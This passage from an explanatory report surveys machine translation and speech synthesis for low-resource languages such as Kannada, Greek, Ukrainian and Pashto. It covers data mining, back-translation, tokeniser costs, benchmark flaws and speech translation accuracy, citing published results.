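1. Collect web pages, split them into sentences and use a language identifier to sort out the Kannada and the English.
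2. Run every sentence through an encoder, a model that turns it into a list of numbers. The encoder has learned to give sentences with the same meaning similar numbers, whatever the language.
3. For each sentence, search the other language for its nearest neighbours.
4. Keep the pairs that are close enough.

The embedding of the Kannada sentence *Nānu nāḷe baruvudilla* should be close to that of "I will not come tomorrow". It may be almost as close to that of "I will come tomorrow", and if only that English sentence is on the web, the two could be paired as translations despite having opposite meanings.

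Costa-jussà and colleagues, who built encoders for 148 languages, acknowledge that mined data is often noisy and biased and that its quality is hard to check. The problem is worst for the languages that most need the data, because language identifiers make more mistakes with languages for which they had little training data. Some of the text labelled "Kannada" or "Dinka" before mining may therefore not be in those languages.

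Both teams have responded by filtering more strictly and adding small amounts of professional translation. Alastruey and colleagues found that their language identifier gave lower confidence scores to text in low-resource languages, even when it identified the language correctly. A single cut-off would have discarded much of the good text, so they set a separate one for each language.

Meta's own test of mining only weakly supports the method. Meta trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without newly mined sentence pairs. With them, Greek rose from 47.4 to 48.8 chrF++, and N'Ko from 13.0 to 13.7. Meta calls the method effective, but the average score for translation into English barely changed, from 42.09 to 42.16, and for the very low-resource languages it fell slightly, from 37.71 to 37.67. There were only around 100,000 new pairs, in about 60 languages, so the result is better evidence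 about this batch than about mining in general.

### Back-translation

Most languages with any presence on the web have far more ordinary text than translated text. Back-translation turns the ordinary text into training data. To train an English-to-Kannada translator, developers take a sentence that a Kannada speaker wrote and have an existing model translate it into English. They then train the new model to produce the original Kannada sentence from the machine-translated English.

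Because the helper model translates from Kannada into English, its mistakes are all on the English side, where they do less harm, and the new model learns to write Kannada from real Kannada text. Most systems are weak at writing low-resource languages, but the helper model avoids this problem because it only has to translate into English.

Alastruey and colleagues produced about 400 million such pairs in some 2,000 languages and kept about 230 million after filtering. In a trial on a small model, adding filtered back-translations raised scores for translation out of English from 17.0 to 20.8 for low-resource languages and from 20.0 to 24.3 for very low-resource ones. Scores for high-resource languages rose less, from 44.7 to 46.3.

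High-resource languages kept improving as the synthetic share of the training mix rose to 75%, but translation from very low-resource languages into English improved most at a 20% share. At 75%, the gain was only about half as large, probably because the helper model is worst at those languages. Back-translation therefore helps a language like Kannada, which has a passable translator and a lot of untranslated text, much more than a language with neither.

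### Related languages and limited room

A model that learns many languages together can reuse what they share. This is called transfer, and it explains how a model can translate a language well with almost no parallel text. *LingBench++* (2025) reports scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on only about ten FLORES sentences per language. Asturian, in Joshi and colleagues' class 1, scored 73.9 into English and 69.9 out of it on chrF, which is chrF++ without the word comparison. That is not far below Afrikaans, in class 3, which scored 83.2 and 73.9. Asturian is closely related to Spanish, so the model can draw on what it learned from Spanish text.

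Transfer depends heavily on the writing system. Translations from English into Acehnese, an Indonesian language, scored 46.4 in Latin script and 6.1 in Arabic script. Most of the knowledge needed to translate Acehnese is the same in both scripts, but the model could not transfer it from one to the other.

Adding languages to a model can also make it worse at translating each one, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality. A model has a fixed number of parameters to hold the vocabulary, spelling and grammar of every language it learns. Related languages can share some of those parameters, but unrelated ones leave less room for each other. Training time is limited too, so steps spent on Dinka leave fewer for Greek.

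Alastruey and colleagues saw signs of this in OMT-NLLB when they also trained it to reproduce untranslated text. Of the 114 languages that got such text, 105 improved, and the average gain across all 114 was 5.2 points. The model's overall FLORES score rose only from 49.6 to 49.7. Much of the difference arises because the overall score includes languages and directions that got nothing new, but the researchers think some languages also got worse.

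Larger models translate better, and the languages that smaller models translate poorly benefit most. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tested two sizes of TranslateGemma, an open translation model from Google. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised the first of the paper's two automatic scores by 2.7 points for translation from English into Danish, 6.3 into Greek and 32.2 into Azerbaijani.

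NLLB-200's largest version, with 54.5 billion parameters, instead uses a design called mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only some of the parameters. This lets the model have more parameters without a matching rise in computing per sentence.

A developer can also focus on fewer languages. *Sunflower* (2025), a model specialising in Ugandan languages, scored 45 on translation from Lugbara into English, compared with 25 for Google's more general Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored slightly higher on Kinyarwanda, which has more data.

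Specialising seems to work best on top of broad training. Alastruey and colleagues tuned models for 25 languages and also let them look up similar translated sentences. Plain Llama's average score for translating from English into the 20 hardest languages, including Dinka, rose from 9.4 to 20.1. OMT-LLaMA scored 24.1 before any tuning and 29.3 afterwards.

### What the tests found

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested NLLB-200 on FLORES-200, a benchmark they built for the purpose. It allows translation between any two of 202 languages, in both directions, for a total of 40,602 directions. They reported BLEU scores 44% higher than the previous best, so a score of 10 would have risen to 14.4. They also had people rate translations and checked for insults that the model had added.

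FLORES and BOUQuET covered too few languages to test Omnilingual MT. The Bible is the only text available in close to 1,600 languages, so Alastruey and colleagues kept the Gospel of John out of the training data and used it as a test. They used an automatic metric to estimate the scores human raters would give on a scale of 1 to 5, and counted a language as passable at 2.5, where the translation usually conveys the core meaning of a sentence.

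NLLB-200, from 2022, produced passable translations into English from 221 languages, and OMT-LLaMA did so from 440. All the models reached a score of 3.5, which the paper calls good, for only about 130 languages. So the newer models translate passably from twice as many languages as NLLB-200, but the number they translate well has hardly changed.

Human raters later compared OMT-LLaMA with its strongest rival in 57 translation directions. OMT-LLaMA scored higher in 44 of them, and its average score was 3.38, against 2.67 for the rival. The gap was widest for translation from better-resourced into lower-resource languages, where the averages were 2.99 and 1.61. In a few directions, such as Spanish to Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, most translations from both systems got the lowest possible score.

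### Reading a language and writing it

These models are much better at translating from a low-resource language than into one. When translating from Bambara, a model can recognize some words, infer the rest from context and produce fluent English, which it has learned thoroughly. To translate into Bambara, it has to get every word and ending right. In the *LingBench++* sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7 from Bambara into English and 2.1 from English into Bambara. With scores like these, a Bambara speaker might get a rough message across in English but could not read a reply translated into Bambara.

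*ChiKhaPo* (2025) found the same gap in tests of vocabulary. Llama 3.1 scored 45.4 on understanding Telugu words and 19.7 on producing them. For Sindhi, the scores were 40.3 and 10.1. BLOOMZ, an open model with Telugu in its training data, had no such gap in Telugu (64.3 and 68.5), so the weakness comes from too little training in the language rather than from the language itself.

When Alastruey and colleagues translated the Gospel out of English, rival models produced near-random output beyond 300 to 400 languages, while their own did so only beyond about 1,200. However, all the models often produced text in the wrong language, so most of the scores include a correction for this, and no automatic metric can measure whether a sentence in one of these languages is grammatical. For many of the 1,200, the output is probably recognisable as the right language but not good enough to use.

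### Where Greek, Kannada and Ukrainian stand

*mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives FLORES scores in both directions for each region of the world. The table shows chrF++ scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which in most regions scored highest of the three language models tested.

| Region | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Western, northern and southern Europe (includes Greek) | 66.2 | 56.9 |
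| Eastern Europe (includes Ukrainian) | 63.9 | 51.1 |
| South Asia (includes Kannada) | 59.6 | 39.2 |
| Africa | 46.2 | 32.0 |

These are regional averages, and individual languages can be well above or below them. Kannada probably does better than the South Asian average, which languages such as Santali lower. Google has released several newer models since, so the gaps between regions are more useful than the absolute figures.

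Translations from South Asian languages into English score much closer to those from European languages than to those from African languages. Translations from English into South Asian languages score 20 points lower, twice the drop for western European languages. Part of the extra drop may come from the scoring rather than the translations.

*Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* reports a more recent score for Greek of 86.8, for translation from English by the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma. That is about the same as Czech and Arabic (both 86.5), below Danish (92.7) and far above Azerbaijani (71.7). Scores that high must come from a trained metric like COMET, so small differences between languages mean little. Still, a language that scores about the same as Czech and Arabic is not short of translation by world standards.

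### Faults in the test sets

All of this relies on test sets that have problems. FLORES translators are given isolated English sentences, which can omit information that other languages require. To translate "Dr Kovalenko arrived" into Ukrainian, for example, a translator has to choose a masculine or feminine verb and, without context, may choose wrongly. A machine translation with the correct verb then loses points. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) point out in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* that some FLORES languages were not translated from English. According to the documentation, translators for several languages worked from Spanish, French, Russian or Arabic versions, but it does not list those languages.

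*Recovered in Translation* (2026) objects that FLORES texts are too short to test complex Ukrainian grammar. Models may also have seen the answers during training. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports that EuroLLM, the top model in its comparison of European languages, had been trained on FLORES data. EuroLLM scored 20.6 BLEU and the runner-up 19.2, and that training could explain such a small lead.

Meta addresses this problem with BOUQuET, a collection of paragraphs originally written in eight languages other than English, covering both everyday and formal speech. BOUQuET also tells translators who is speaking to whom, which should remove many of the guesses they would otherwise have to make. However, Meta still depends on outside suppliers whose work it often cannot read.

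The Bible test is harder to defend because language models have probably read the whole Bible, about 30% of the verses in John closely resemble verses elsewhere in it, and the style is often archaic. The estimate that 440 languages have passable translation is therefore probably too high for ordinary text. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge the test's flaws but use it because most of the 1,600 languages have no other test.

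### Why Kannada costs more to process

Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into these tokens. Most tokenisers today start with the 256 possible bytes, find the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, make it a new token, and repeat until they have 100,000 tokens or more. Words that are common in the sample end up as single tokens.

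"I will not come tomorrow" takes up 24 bytes, and a tokeniser that learned mainly from English will normally have one token for each of its five words. The Kannada sentence, ನಾನು ನಾಳೆ ಬರುವುದಿಲ್ಲ, has three words but takes up 56 bytes, because computers store each Kannada character as three bytes. It could need up to 56 tokens if the tokeniser's training sample contained no Kannada, but might need only a handful if the sample contained plenty.

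Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens for 2,009 FLORES sentences. Their ratios give these averages per sentence:

| Tokeniser | English | Kannada | Kannada relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26 | 234 | 8.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 | 98 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 52 | 1.98 |
| Sarvam-30B (Indian) | 26 | 40 | 1.52 |

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, so the last column also shows how much more the same content costs in Kannada. Models write one token at a time, so a Kannada answer takes longer too, which is a particular problem in live translation. Models can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once. ChatGPT's limit in early 2023 was 4,096, enough for about 155 average English sentences but only 17 in Kannada.

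*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined how this affected ChatGPT users. Telugu and Amharic texts took so many tokens that most test questions left no room for even one worked example, which usually improves the answer. Speakers of languages that cost more to use also tended to live where people could least afford the service.

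Ahia and colleagues also tested whether a shortage of data fully explained the gap. They trained new tokenisers on the same content in many scripts, with equal amounts of each, and some scripts still needed more tokens than others. Balanced data would therefore reduce the gap but not eliminate it.

Newer tokenisers have greatly narrowed the gap in token counts between English and other languages. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared 24 tokenisers and found that GPT-2's, from 2019, used 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while recent ones use under four times as many. Kannada needed nearly nine times as many tokens as English with GPT-4, but only twice as many with GPT-4o. Typing Kannada in Latin letters reduced the token count by three quarters with GPT-4, but reduces it by only 5% with GPT-4o and increases it with Sarvam's tokeniser.

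Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees in English. At their ratio, the same chats in Kannada would cost about twice as much, or 112,000 rupees. On Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, the Kannada chats would cost about 5,500 rupees, so the choice of model can affect the cost far more than the language does.

Some languages have gained much less. Odia, which has tens of millions of speakers in eastern India, still needs five times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o. Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, needs 13.7 times as many, slightly more than on GPT-4. Sarvam's newer tokeniser lowers these ratios to 1.43 for Odia and 1.81 for Santali, so neither script inherently requires that many tokens.

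Tokenisers affect translation quality as well as cost. Alastruey and colleagues doubled Llama's vocabulary to 256,000 tokens and gave extra weight to underrepresented scripts, such as Greek. This cut the average FLORES sentence across 212 languages from 80.7 tokens to 44.8. In a trial on a small model with the same training data, translation out of English improved from 17.8 to 22.5 chrF++ and translation into English from 35.9 to 38.7. They think the model had been using much of its capacity to piece words back together. The improvement out of English was larger than the one they got from back-translation for low-resource languages, and it required no new translations.

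## Why many languages have no good synthetic voice

Meta's newest translation models accept more than 1,600 languages, but they only produce text. To speak a translation aloud, a system also needs a synthetic voice for the language. Most languages have none, so their speakers get captions at best.

DeepL has no Bengali voice, so a Bengali-speaking patient who used it to talk to a doctor would have to read the doctor's answers as captions. A patient who never went to school, or who learned to read only in another language, could not read them. If a language has no synthetic voice at all, a screen reader cannot read the captions aloud to a blind person. Many people who can read would still rather listen. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes India as a country where many people prefer to use digital services through speech.

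### Recordings clean enough to imitate

Speech recognition has to work for any speaker, so recordings of many people using cheap microphones in noisy rooms are good training data for it. But a synthesis model learns to imitate its recordings, including hiss and echo. If the transcript does not match what the speaker said, the model learns wrong pronunciations.

Syllas, Georgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Prompting for Speaker-Stable Low-Resource Greek TTS*, ran into both problems when they built a Greek voice. They started with about 32 hours of Greek from 412 people in Common Voice, a Mozilla collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. After they removed clips with distortion, background music, wrong transcripts or unsuitable lengths, 15.5 hours from 174 people remained.

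Many of these volunteers had recorded only a few minutes each. A model trained on them drifted towards an average of all the speakers, and its voice changed from one sentence to the next, so the team needed several hours of speech from one person. They prepared two audiobooks, using software to match the audio to the text. They corrected the transcript of the first, 3.5 hours long, by hand. For the second, 7.5 hours long, they relied on automatic filtering. They discarded this second audiobook because the remaining transcript errors made the voice insert syllables that were not in the text.

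Syllas and colleagues made the final voice by adapting Parler-TTS, a model already trained on several European languages, including Spanish, which sounds fairly similar to Greek. They trained it on 23 hours of Greek speech and then on the 3.5-hour audiobook. An earlier Greek-only model had sounded too monotonous and distorted to be worth testing on listeners.

Intelligibility was tested by comparing a speech recogniser's transcript of the synthetic speech with the original text. The word error rate was 10.7%, against 7.8% for human recordings. On a scale of 1 to 5, 25 Greek listeners gave the synthetic voice 4.00 for intelligibility and the human recordings 4.36. They rated the synthetic voice slightly more natural than the human recordings (3.68 against 3.47), but the human clips came from the noisy Common Voice dataset, and the difference could be due to chance.

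The voice still sometimes stressed the wrong syllable, although Greek spelling marks the stress with an accent.

### From spelling to sound

Ukrainian spelling normally does not mark stress, so a text-to-speech system has to predict it. *Context-Aware Lexical Stress Prediction and Phonemization for Ukrainian TTS Systems* (Senyk, Lukianchuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *zamok*, which means "castle" when stressed on the first syllable and "lock" when stressed on the second. The system has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

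Researchers tested several programs that add stress marks to text before a voice reads it. The best one combined a dictionary with a neural network for words the dictionary could not resolve. It stressed 92.5% of words correctly, but got every word right in only 52.0% of sentences. This is close to what independent errors would produce in sentences with eight words of two or more syllables (0.925⁸ ≈ 0.54). For words with more than one possible stress, such as *zamok*, the program was right only 61% of the time.

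Senyk and colleagues had no large collection of Ukrainian text with stress marks to learn from, so they made one from speech, where stress is audible. They trained a speech recogniser to write down the stress along with the letters and ran it on Voice of America recordings, which produced about 135,000 sentences with stress marks. They used these sentences to train the neural network.

In *UAcDiT*, Peleshko, Peleshko and colleagues report that a newer model gets 88–90% of words correct, but they used their own test set and took some of the stress labels from an automatic tool. They report 87–89% for the earlier neural network on the same set, so the improvement is small.

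These figures measure written marks rather than speech, though better marks should lead to better speech. Hebrew has a similar problem with stress. *Phonikud* (2025) presents a system that converts Hebrew text into phonetic symbols before synthesis. It reports that on 250 sentences with ambiguous words, the system's speech placed the stress correctly significantly more often than that of the other Hebrew systems tested.

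Ukrainian consonants also change when they are next to each other. In *shistdesiat*, "sixty", the first *t* is silent and the *s* before that *t* is pronounced *z*. Senyk and colleagues wrote rules for such changes and got only about six words wrong in a test of 487. Writing rules like these takes linguists who know the language well. Without the rules, a model needs enough recordings to learn the patterns.

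A synthetic voice that reads novels well could still get a date or a dose wrong, because numbers and names need their own treatment. To read "1995" aloud in Russian, for example, a system has to expand it into four words, *tysyacha devyatsot devyanosto pyat'*. In *SEAM* (2026), a study of French, Kazakh and Russian voices, raters had to penalise any voice that misread a number, an abbreviation or a name.

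### What 37 languages of Bible recordings can produce

For many languages, the Bible is the only long text that has been carefully recorded in full. *OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from Open Bible, a platform whose licence allows reuse and redistribution. The collection has 3,469 hours of speech in 37 languages, including 105 hours of Kannada and 93 hours each of Telugu and Tamil.

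The recordings came as whole chapters, so the researchers had to cut them into verses. For 28 languages, they had files with the timing of each word. For the other nine, they used software that estimates where each word begins. They then worked out which narrator had read each book and removed clips that were very long or whose length did not match their text.

The researchers trained three kinds of text-to-speech model from scratch in each language: EveryVoice, VITS and F5-TTS. They compared these with two ready-made systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro text-to-speech and OmniVoice, an open model trained on 581,000 hours of speech in more than 600 languages. Each system generated speech for 500 verses, which a speech recogniser from Meta then transcribed.

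In ten of the languages, three native speakers also rated each system's reading of 60 sentences on a single 1-to-5 scale covering both naturalness and intelligibility. The sentences were 20 Bible verses, 20 sentences from FLEURS and 20 from BOUQuET. The table gives word error rates for the verses, with the listeners' scores in brackets.

| Language | Human recordings | Gemini | OmniVoice | EveryVoice |
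|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannada | 15.3% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| Tamil | 20.5% | 23.7% | 19.3% | 18.2% |
| Telugu | 18.5% (4.26) | 17.6% (4.77) | 13.9% (4.59) | 14.3% (4.24) |
| Swahili | 7.3% (4.14) | 3.7% (4.88) | 4.0% (4.71) | 2.6% (4.55) |
| Oromo | 24.1% (3.58) | 41.8% (2.50) | 30.5% (3.49) | 21.9% (4.18) |
| Yoruba | 6.6% (3.94) | 31.9% (2.36) | 10.3% (2.83) | 5.9% (2.93) |
| Haitian Creole | 50.5% (2.70) | 15.1% (4.82) | 38.4% (2.18) | 42.3% (2.90) |

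No listeners rated the Kannada voices, but the voices' error rates are close to the Telugu ones in all three systems, so Kannada listeners would probably be fairly satisfied too. VITS and F5-TTS did much worse in Kannada, with error rates of 30.3% and 47.3%.

EveryVoice had the lowest average error rate, 17.0%, although it is the smallest of the three models trained from scratch. Training it took about 25 hours per language on two graphics processors. So training an intelligible voice takes fairly little computing once a language has around 100 hours of clean, matched recordings, but few languages do.

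Gemini's results depended heavily on whether Google supported the language. Its average error rate was 3.9% in the two supported African languages, Egyptian Arabic and Swahili, and 40.6% in the sixteen unsupported ones. Part of this gap comes from the recogniser, which also got about 21% of words wrong in human recordings of the unsupported languages, compared with 6% for the supported ones. Gemini itself added about 20 points in the unsupported languages. Google has since added Hausa and Akan, two of the unsupported languages, to its live translation model.

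The Haitian Creole results suggest a fault in the training data. The recogniser could transcribe Gemini's Haitian Creole, but it got half the words wrong in the human recordings, which listeners also disliked. The software may have cut many verses in the wrong place, because Haitian Creole is one of the nine languages without timing files. The EveryVoice model trained on those clips also did poorly with both the recogniser and the listeners.

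In Yoruba, the recogniser transcribed EveryVoice's speech almost perfectly, but listeners rated it only 2.93. This may be because Yoruba uses pitch to distinguish words. When the pitch is wrong, a recogniser can sometimes work out the right word from context, but a native listener will notice the mistake.

Scripture is narrow training data for a general-purpose voice. It is formal and repetitive, and people reading it aloud never have to say a phone number, the name of a medicine or "Sorry, could you repeat that?" EveryVoice had the best average rating of the synthetic voices on Bible verses, but its ratings fell on encyclopedia and conversational sentences, where Gemini did better overall. The error rates in the table also favour EveryVoice because it was trained on the same kind of text.

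Even so, in the four lowest-resourced languages that listeners rated (Hausa, Oromo, Shona and Yoruba), EveryVoice performed better than the other synthetic voices on non-biblical text. For speakers of such languages, a voice trained on the Bible may be the best available.

### Commercial and open voices in Kannada

Anand and colleagues ran a much larger listening test in ten Indian languages, including Kannada. More than 1,900 native speakers heard pairs of synthetic clips and chose the better one, making over 120,000 comparisons. Some of the sentences mixed in English, as people do in everyday speech, and some contained numerals or formulas.

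Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of seven systems tested, won 70% of its comparisons and ranked first in every language except Marathi, where it was about level with a voice from the American company ElevenLabs. IndicF5, the only open model, won 19%. Kannada therefore has a good synthetic voice by the standards of Indian languages, but an organisation that wants to run a free model on its own computers gets a much worse one.

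IndicF5 also fell further behind when the text used numerals and symbols instead of spelling everything out in words. Its rating in the study dropped from 850 to 785, while the rating of Bulbul, a commercial system for Indian languages, rose from 1,013 to 1,048.

Comparing two clips directly also avoids a weakness of 1-to-5 ratings. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that such scores cannot be compared between papers, because they depend too much on the listeners and the set-up. The Greek voice's 4.00 and the Telugu voice's 4.24 therefore do not show which voice is better. *NepTTS-Bench* (2026) found the same problem with published Nepali scores, so it had 180 native speakers rate 40 systems or voices under the same conditions.

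### Pashto, with 60 million speakers and two verified commercial voices

Pashto has 60 to 80 million speakers, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In *PashtoTTS-Bench*, Rahman (2026) could verify only two commercial voices for it, Microsoft's GulNawaz and Latifa. Rahman left out Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs because their Pashto support was unconfirmed, so other voices may exist. Meta's MMS project has released voices for more than 1,100 languages, but not for Pashto.

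Pashto uses a form of the Arabic script with eight letters that Arabic, Persian and Urdu lack. One of its other letters can stand for either the consonant *w* or a long *u*. Nobody has published a pronunciation dictionary or a full set of pronunciation rules for Pashto, so a multilingual model can only approximate its pronunciation from related languages.

Rahman lists five ways a Pashto voice can fail: it may reject the text, speak a neighbouring language, merge distinct Pashto sounds, use flat or unnatural intonation, or confuse letters that look alike. The benchmark checks automatically for the first two and measures intelligibility. Each system reads 400 sentences, half from FLEURS and half from Common Voice. Language identifiers check whether the speech is Pashto, and speech recognisers transcribe it. As a control, Rahman gave the Pashto sentences to one of Microsoft's Urdu voices.

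| Voice | Word error, FLEURS | Word error, Common Voice | FLEURS clips identified as Pashto |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVoice, automatic voice | 24.1% | 27.4% | 100% |
| Microsoft GulNawaz | 32.8% | 39.5% | 100% |
| Microsoft Latifa | 35.6% | 47.7% | 100% |
| OmniVoice, imitating GulNawaz | 45.4% | 34.8% | 99% |
| Urdu voice (control) | 90.1% | 92.0% | 3% |

On human recordings of FLEURS sentences, the same recogniser got 47.9% of words wrong, more than for any of the synthetic Pashto voices. The recogniser is poor at Pashto and makes fewer errors on slow, noise-free audio than on recordings of real people, so this result does not mean the synthetic voices are clearer than native speakers. The same effect probably explains why several synthetic Kannada and Telugu voices had lower error rates than the human recordings.

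Some of the checking tools failed as well. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, labelled none of the clips as Pashto, even though the language is on its list. A check on whether the transcripts were in the right script gave the Urdu voice a perfect score because Urdu and Pashto share most of their letters. The other two language identifiers detected the Urdu voice, but on the Common Voice sentences, one identified 98% of GulNawaz's clips as Pashto and the other 65%.

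Rahman had trained the second recogniser used in the study and had built a dataset from Microsoft's Pashto voices, which could have biased the results. But the voices ranked in the same order with the independent recogniser used for the table. The study included no ratings from native listeners, so it can't show whether any of the voices sounds natural.

### Cloned voices and direct speech models

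Voice cloning needs only a short recording of the person to imitate. The recording captures the speaker's timbre and pace, but contains very little information about how to pronounce a language. The model must already have learned pronunciation from many hours of other people's speech, so a short clip of a Dinka speaker is not enough to make it speak Dinka.

OmniVoice's Pashto results also suggest that voice cloning can make synthetic speech less reliable. When OmniVoice imitated the GulNawaz voice, its error rate was higher on both sets of sentences than with an automatic voice, and it produced no audio for five sentences.

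Cloning models do reduce the data needed when they have already been trained on a close relative of the language. Guzmán and colleagues report that OmniVoice did as well in Chhattisgarhi (15.0%), which is very similar to Hindi and was the only unsupported South Asian language in the comparison, as in supported South Asian languages (15.4%). In Kikuyu, a major language of Kenya, OmniVoice got 36.9% of words wrong, compared with 8.5% for an EveryVoice model trained on 87 hours of Kikuyu.

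A direct speech translator can in principle skip text altogether, which would help with languages that people rarely write. It would not need pronunciation rules or transcripts for the output language, but it would still need recordings to learn the sounds. Developers often make its paired training recordings by having a synthetic voice read translated text aloud, which they cannot do if the language has no synthetic voice.

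Another option is to borrow a voice from a related language. *Kinship in Speech* (2025) used Kannada, Telugu, Hindi and Marathi systems to speak Sanskrit and two smaller languages, Konkani and Kurukh, and asked native speakers how natural the speech sounded. The Kannada system worked better than the Marathi one for the Konkani of the Canara coast, in Karnataka, but the Marathi system worked better for the Konkani of Maharashtra, where Marathi is the main language.

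Kurukh belongs to the same language family as Kannada, but listeners preferred Kurukh speech from the Hindi system, possibly because most Kurukh speakers live among speakers of Hindi and related languages. Each test used only five synthetic clips per system, so the results are more useful for choosing which voice to adapt first than for judging whether a voice is good enough to use.

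## Speech translation accuracy and delay measured across languages

In tests that compare languages, speech translation systems lose the most accuracy when they turn sound into words. This step comes well before the synthetic voice, which reads out the translation it receives even if that translation is wrong.

### Ten systems in 1,980 directions

Du and colleagues tested ten systems on FLEURS recordings in 45 languages. Each system translated speech in every language into text in the other 44, for a total of 1,980 directions. The systems included Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Meta's direct model SeamlessM4T, a cascade that passes the output of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper to Meta's translator NLLB, and three models called ESRT that Du and colleagues built. The 45 languages included Greek but not Kannada or Ukrainian. The table does include Tamil, which is related to Kannada, and Russian,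 which is related to Ukrainian.

The scores are spBLEU, averaged over the 44 output languages. The set of languages is nearly the same in every row, so it is fairly safe to compare rows.

| Spoken language | Whisper + NLLB | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | SeamlessM4T | ESRT-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.5 | 34.2 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Spanish | 22.8 | 26.1 | 15.9 | 25.8 |
| Russian | 23.7 | 26.7 | 18.3 | 27.3 |
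| Arabic | 21.1 | 22.2 | 15.7 | 25.8 |
| Greek | 21.1 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 24.4 |
| Tamil | 12.9 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 17.6 |
| Bengali | 8.0 | 20.6 | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| Lao | 6.3 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 14.4 |
| Burmese | 0.1 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| All 45 languages | 19.4 | 20.3 | 15.3 | 23.9 |

The cascade scored almost as high as Gemini on Arabic speech, but on Bengali speech it scored 8.0 to Gemini's 20.6. Its translator, NLLB, probably did not cause the low Bengali score, because the same cascade scored 84.3 on COMET when it translated English speech into Bengali, not far below its 86.2 for Greek. Translation models usually read a language better than they write it, so NLLB could very likely have translated a correct Bengali transcript, but Whisper did not produce one. The contrast is even sharper for Burmese, where the cascade failed almost completely on Burmese speech but scored 79.8 on COMET when it translated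 English speech into Burmese.

When recognition collapses like this, a better translator doesn't help. NLLB can turn a garbled transcript into a fluent English sentence about something else. The translations into all 44 languages use the same transcript, so a bad one spoils them all, and a better Bengali recogniser would improve them all.

Direct speech translation models still have to learn speech recognition. The ESRT models produce a transcript before the translation, and their training starts with transcription alone. When Du and colleagues skipped the transcription-only stage, the middle-sized model's average COMET score for translating English speech into 15 languages fell from 87.1 to 67.9.

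The ranking is reversed for Greek. The cascade scores 21.1, close to its 22.8 for Spanish, while Gemini scores 13.5, about half its Spanish score. Gemini translated English speech into Greek well (87.1 on COMET), so the problem is probably in how it processes Greek audio. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper models and is not the one in the Google Translate app, where Greek speakers may well get better results. Across all ten systems, scores for Greek speech range from 0.7, for Google's open model Gemma 4 12B, to 24.4. The choice of system therefore affects a Greek speaker's results more than speaking Greek instead of Spanish does.

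Du and colleagues treat a COMET score of 80 or more as generally good. ESRT-12B reached that score in 79% of translation directions, the cascade in 52%, Gemini in 47% and SeamlessM4T in 6%. SeamlessM4T averaged 85.3 when translating from English speech, so a test that used only English speech would have made it look about as good as the others.

### Recognition in 1,600 languages

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech recogniser from Meta for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no recogniser had covered before. The paper mostly reports character error rates, which count errors by character instead of by word. If one letter in the Kannada word *baruvudilla* is wrong, the word error rate counts the whole word as wrong, while the character error rate counts only that letter. Character error rates are therefore lower and penalise languages with long words less.

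On the 81 FLEURS languages that both systems cover, Meta's largest model got 5.6% of characters wrong, while Whisper large-v3, the version in Du and colleagues' cascade, got 22.6% wrong. In eight well-resourced languages on another test set, Whisper did slightly better, with an error rate of 2.0% against 2.4% for Meta's model. Whisper's high average error rate on FLEURS comes from the many languages that it accepts but transcribes badly.

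Meta's results also suggest how much transcribed speech a recogniser needs. The average character error rate was 3.1% for languages with more than 50 hours and 18.0% for those with fewer than 10. The rate was below 10% in about 95% of the languages with at least ten hours, but in only 36% of those with less. A small project could collect ten hours of transcribed speech, but not the million sentence pairs that a good text translator needs.

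For a language with no training data, users can give a special version of the model ten transcribed recordings as examples. In 32 languages the researchers had held back from training, this version got 14.4% of characters wrong, compared with 26.3% for the better of two ordinary models.

The paper's average error rates for language groups are the reverse of what one might expect. They are 4.4% for Nilo-Saharan languages, the African group that includes Dinka, 7.3% for Dravidian languages, which include Kannada, and 9.1% for Indo-European languages, which include Greek and Ukrainian. This is probably because the recordings differ. Many small languages appear mainly in a collection of clean recordings with a handful of speakers per language, while bigger languages are also tested on recordings with background noise and many more voices. *Omnilingual ASR* warns against comparing error rates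 from different collections.

One of Meta's smaller models got 6% of characters wrong on the clean collection, 9% on FLEURS, 16% on Common Voice and 26% on Meta's own, more varied recordings. The collections also cover different languages, so noise and spontaneous speech account for only part of the increase. Still, FLEURS consists of sentences read aloud and is clearly one of the easier collections. Someone describing a pain in a noisy waiting room should expect worse results than those measured on FLEURS, in English as well as in Bengali.

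Systems also do better on a test when they have trained on similar recordings. When Meta's researchers left FLEURS out of one model's training data, that model's error rate on FLEURS rose from 12.0% to 21.0%. Du and colleagues trained their ESRT models on FLEURS, so part of ESRT-12B's lead in the table above probably comes from that training.

### The extra cost of speaking

Beyene and colleagues compared translation into English from written and spoken versions of the FLORES material. The table gives chrF++ scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model several generations old.

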